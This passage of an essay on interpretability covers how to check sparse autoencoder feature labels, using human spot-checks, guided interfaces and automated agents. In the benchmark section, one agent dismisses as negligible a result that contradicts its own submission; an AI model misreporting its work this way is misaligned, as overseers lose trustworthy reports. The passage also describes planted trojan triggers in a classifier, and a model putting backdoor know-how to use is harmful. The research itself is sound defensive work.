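The reader also needs near misses, such as the CAT scan sentence for the cat label. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Random passages would rarely expose this, as with the label "2000 and 2001", but a sentence such as "the bus stop is closed" would. But good near misses are hard to produce in bulk. EleutherAI tried taking them from features with similar directions, but did not fully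 account for features that are active together. It also found that language models are not good at writing texts that almost contain a concept.

Mixing in a few unmarked features from a model with random weights would show how easily the reader is satisfied. Heap and colleagues found that automated scores can rate such features about as highly as those of a trained model. If a reader approves 24 of 30 real features and 9 of 10 random ones, she has learned that the pages look coherent, but very little about what the model learned in training. These decoys do not test whether she notices wrong labels, because a random-model feature that responds to "Stark" and is labelled "Stark" has the correct label. To test that, the browser would have to swap the labels of some similar features.

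Finally, readers need a public place to record both passes and failures. In 2024 EleutherAI planned to put its automatic labels on Neuronpedia so that people could red-team them, or deliberately search for failures. The failures they found would be much more informative if they also listed the labels that passed, because anyone could then calculate a failure rate.

### Thirty features in an hour

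Suppose a paper claims that most features in its SAE respond to a pattern that people can recognise. A reader with an hour could test the claim as follows:

1. Before starting, publish the list of eligible features, the random seed and the pass marks.
2. Use the seed to draw 30 features, and spend two minutes on each.
3. Read the feature's examples with the label hidden, and write a short description of the pattern.
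4. Look at ten unseen texts, of which exactly five activate the feature, and mark the five.
5. Reveal the answers and the label, and record everything.

The five activating texts should cover the whole range of activation, and the other five should include near misses. Someone other than the authors or the reader should choose the texts.

A reader who guesses has C(10,5) = 252 equally likely ways to mark five texts out of ten. The chance that exactly k of her five are right is

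P(k) = C(5,k) × C(5,5 − k) / 252

| Pass mark for one feature | Winning choices | Chance of passing by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of the 5 | 126 | 50% |
| At least 4 of the 5 | 26 | 10.3% |
| All 5 | 1 | 0.4% |

A pass mark of three is far too easy, and a mark of five would fail a good feature over a single mistake. With a mark of four, someone who only guesses will pass about 3 of the 30 features and has less than a 1% chance of passing 8 or more.

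Eight passes would therefore show that the reader was not merely guessing, but the paper's claim is about most features, so supporting it takes many more passes over the whole hour. Suppose only half of the features have a recognisable pattern and the reader passes all of those. Lucky guesses on the other half would raise her expected pass rate to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.103, or about 55%. To support the claim, the whole 95% interval around her result should lie above that figure, which takes at least 22 passes. With nine or fewer passes, the interval would reach no higher than 48%, which would contradict the claim unless she had failed many good features through haste. A result of 10 to 21 passes would neither support nor contradict the claim.

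An hour of browsing works well as a test only when the claim is true by a wide margin. If she would pass 80% of all features, she has an 87% chance of reaching 22 passes. If she would pass 65%, the claim is still true, but her chance is only about 22%. She would then need more features, or other readers using different seeds.

If she passes 24, she can conclude that most of the eligible features have a pattern clear enough for her to separate activating texts from the alternatives she was given. If the authors removed thousands of features before making the list, her result doesn't cover those. It also doesn't show that the published labels are right, because she never used them. She could test the labels by repeating the exercise with the label visible and the examples hidden. Her result also doesn't show what the features do inside the model.

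The test depends heavily on its near misses. A reader who mistakes the "coff" feature for a coffee feature will pass easily if none of the ten texts mentions a coffin. She also has little time. If she spends 30 seconds on the examples, she has nine seconds for each text, which is enough to read a sentence or two but too little to test a feature that depends on a long passage.

### Faults planted on purpose

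Researchers who plant a fault in a model know the right answer, so they can test the reader as well as the features. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer, in an image classifier. Pasting a smiley emoji onto any picture made the model label it a bullfrog about 96% of the time. The model labelled pictures that happened to contain a fork as cicadas 31% of the time. Other triggers changed the style of the whole picture, for example by making it look like elephant skin.

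The researchers then used nine tools that generate or assemble images to reveal what triggers a given answer. They surveyed 1,000 people, who saw the images for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. One group of 100 saw the output of all nine tools, and each of the other nine groups saw the output of one. The best tools did much better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but none led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none was generally successful with the style triggers. The group that saw everything did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

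One of the approaches resembles a feature browser. The researchers picked the ten internal neurons that most increased the wrong answer and made an image for each. These images helped people less than images made for the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that the model uses several neurons together to detect a trigger, and that many of the neurons shown were barely related to it. SAE features are supposed to reduce the spread of detection across several units, so people might do better with them, but many of the features shown would still be barely related to the trigger.

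The participants had a much easier job than someone who opens a browser to see whether anything is wrong. They knew that a fault existed and which wrong answer it caused, and they had only eight possible triggers to choose from. Suppose the images are 20 times as likely if the trigger is a fork as if it is anything else. With eight equally likely options, a participant should be 20/27, or 74%, confident in "fork". With 10,000 equally likely options, the same images would justify only 0.2% confidence. Someone browsing for faults would also have to allow for there being none. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

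Adebayo and colleagues compared directed and undirected search in one experiment. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to decide whether a classifier of dog breeds was ready to deploy. Some saw a sound model, and others saw one that relied on an irrelevant cue. The researchers warned one group about possible cues but not the other. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none, and rated the model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

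| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (highlights important pixels) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (measures reliance on a named concept) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who used TCAV and had been warned clearly rejected the faulty model. TCAV is the most directed of the three methods, since someone has to name the suspicious concept before the method can test for it. The warning may also have made people stricter in general, because those using TCAV rated the sound model a point lower when warned.

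*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective even when nobody knows the cue in advance. It proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation in that situation. A good score would show that the explanation contains the necessary information, but someone with no particular suspicion still has to notice it.

A reader of a feature browser can direct her search by choosing a kind of fault before she starts. If she only asks whether anything is wrong with the SAE, she has no way to decide what to open or when to stop. She could instead ask, for example, whether labels about food describe the food or only the spelling. She would then collect the food labels, write near misses such as "coffin", and count the failures. If she finds none, she has evidence against that one fault and almost none about the others.

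### Interfaces that guide the reader

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that takes users from a concept to a feature and then to a test. The user types a concept, and the system suggests clearer wording and shows which of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B have SAE features with similar labels. The user then picks a feature from a map, reads its examples, tries it on their own text, and finally raises or lowers its activation to see how the model's output changes.

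The most useful part for catching bad labels is a chart that plots each example's activation against its similarity in meaning to the label. For a well-labelled feature, the points lie roughly along the diagonal. A text with high activation but low similarity suggests that the feature responds to something the label omits. Texts in the opposite corner fit the label but barely activate the feature. In one demonstration, an expert opened a feature with a label about plants and saw a stray point with high activation and low similarity. The text, which would have been one of dozens of snippets on an ordinary page, used "plant" to mean a factory.

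Twelve computer science students with some knowledge of SAEs tried the system. They had 20 minutes of training, 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", and 20 minutes to explore a concept of their own. They then rated ten statements about the system, and the average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. One participant valued seeing the texts where activation and label disagreed. These results show that the students liked the tool, but the study had no comparison group, and Li and colleagues don't report how often participants chose a suitable feature or noticed a wrong label.

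ConceptViz also guides users with the labels it is supposed to help check, so a search for plants will not lead to a plant feature labelled "legal terms". *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, describes an interface that relies on labels even more. It starts from prepared lists of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and by default shows only features whose labels have a similarity above 0.5 to one of them. This filter is meant to spare researchers the confusion of noisy or low-quality features. That makes sense for studying how a model organises food and animals, but someone checking a claim about the typical feature needs to see the features the filter removes. The designers of a guided interface choose the concepts, the cut-off and the order of the steps, and any of these choices can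 exaggerate how interpretable an SAE is as much as a paper's choice of examples can.

### Language models that take the test

A language model can also take the ten-text test. It reads a label and a few texts and predicts which texts activate the feature, a method Paulo and colleagues call detection. If the label is about the tight end, a position in American football, the model should pick the sentence about the player Rob Gronkowski and not the one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with an open model. A person spending two minutes on each feature would need 50,000 hours.

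Scoring methods that use little compute have known weaknesses. EleutherAI's detection test used random non-activating texts, which are easy to reject. In its other main test, fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues also used, the scorer does reasonably well when the right words are marked but "utterly fails" to spot marks on the wrong words, even though those words are chosen at random. Both tests also judge a feature by the text it responds to, which does not suit every feature. One feature in a small Pythia model was active on prepositions, punctuation and other unrelated tokens, so no description of its examples would pass. But it made the output tokens "her", "she" and "herself" more likely, which gave it a clear role.

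Since late 2025 researchers have built agents, language models that run a series of experiments and use each result to choose the next. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes four possible explanations from a feature's top ten examples. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the model, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. One feature of a Qwen model had a label about English contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", near misses that a careful reader would test by hand, found no activity, and narrowed the description to "can't".

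Han and colleagues compared their agent's labels with Neuronpedia-style labels written by the same language model. New texts generated from the agent's labels activated the feature much more often, with the success rate rising from 0.12 to 0.67 in the best case. The agent's labels had a smaller advantage in predicting activity on other texts, and none in one layer. The first result partly follows from the method, since the agent keeps explanations whose texts activate the feature. The sample was also small, with ten random features from each of four layers in three models.

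*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. The system then revises the label up to four times and ranks all the versions on seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because each original label was ranked against as many as four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Individual cases are more persuasive. For example, one original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting but missed that the feature responded to informal French, which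 all four revisions mentioned.

*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that can handle features like the one for "her" and "she". The agent keeps separate hypotheses about what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output, and tests the second by changing the feature's activation while the model runs. It also turns successful revisions into reusable skills for later features. This saves work, but a flawed skill learned on one feature could then affect thousands of labels.

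### Checking the checkers

Agents can run a sensible experiment and then misread it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, each a combination of model and software, on 20 concepts. For each concept, the agent had to find the best feature among 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. This search needs the same skills as checking existing labels. The agents wrote their own test texts, and the researchers then judged the chosen features on texts the agents had never seen, including hard negatives such as an English passage about Portuguese.

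The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at finding features that separate the concept from the controls, close to the 98.9 for reference features chosen by experts. At finding features that push the model's output towards the concept, the best score was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features. A feature can therefore do well on a demanding test of separating the concept from the controls and still have little effect on what the model writes.

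The agents' performance was uneven. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a cat feature, it found a candidate that was active on sentences about cats, but also on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". It correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat", and chose a better one. When it looked for a Portuguese feature, it wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Another agent, GLM-5.2, submitted a feature for clinical symptoms that was strongly active on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed that result as negligible in its report.

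Three other agents submitted features for Portuguese that were inactive on an ordinary Portuguese sentence about rain but active on an English warranty statement. The researchers found this only because they had their own texts to test with. An agent that writes both the label and the test can overlook the same cases in both, as can a human author.

People could spend their hour measuring how often the automated checker is wrong. Suppose the checker approves a million labels, and a reader tests 30 of them, drawn at random with a published seed, using near misses that the checker did not write. If she finds that 3 are wrong, she would estimate an error rate of 10%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 26%, or about 35,000 to 256,000 wrong labels among the million. That range is wide, but nobody would have an independent estimate without her test.

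She and the checker would still miss any kind of fault that the test does not cover. Nobody had asked Robert_AIZI to compare a feature's name with its median activation. He noticed the problem while reading a chart, and a reader who spends two minutes on each of 30 assigned pages has little time to notice anything like that.
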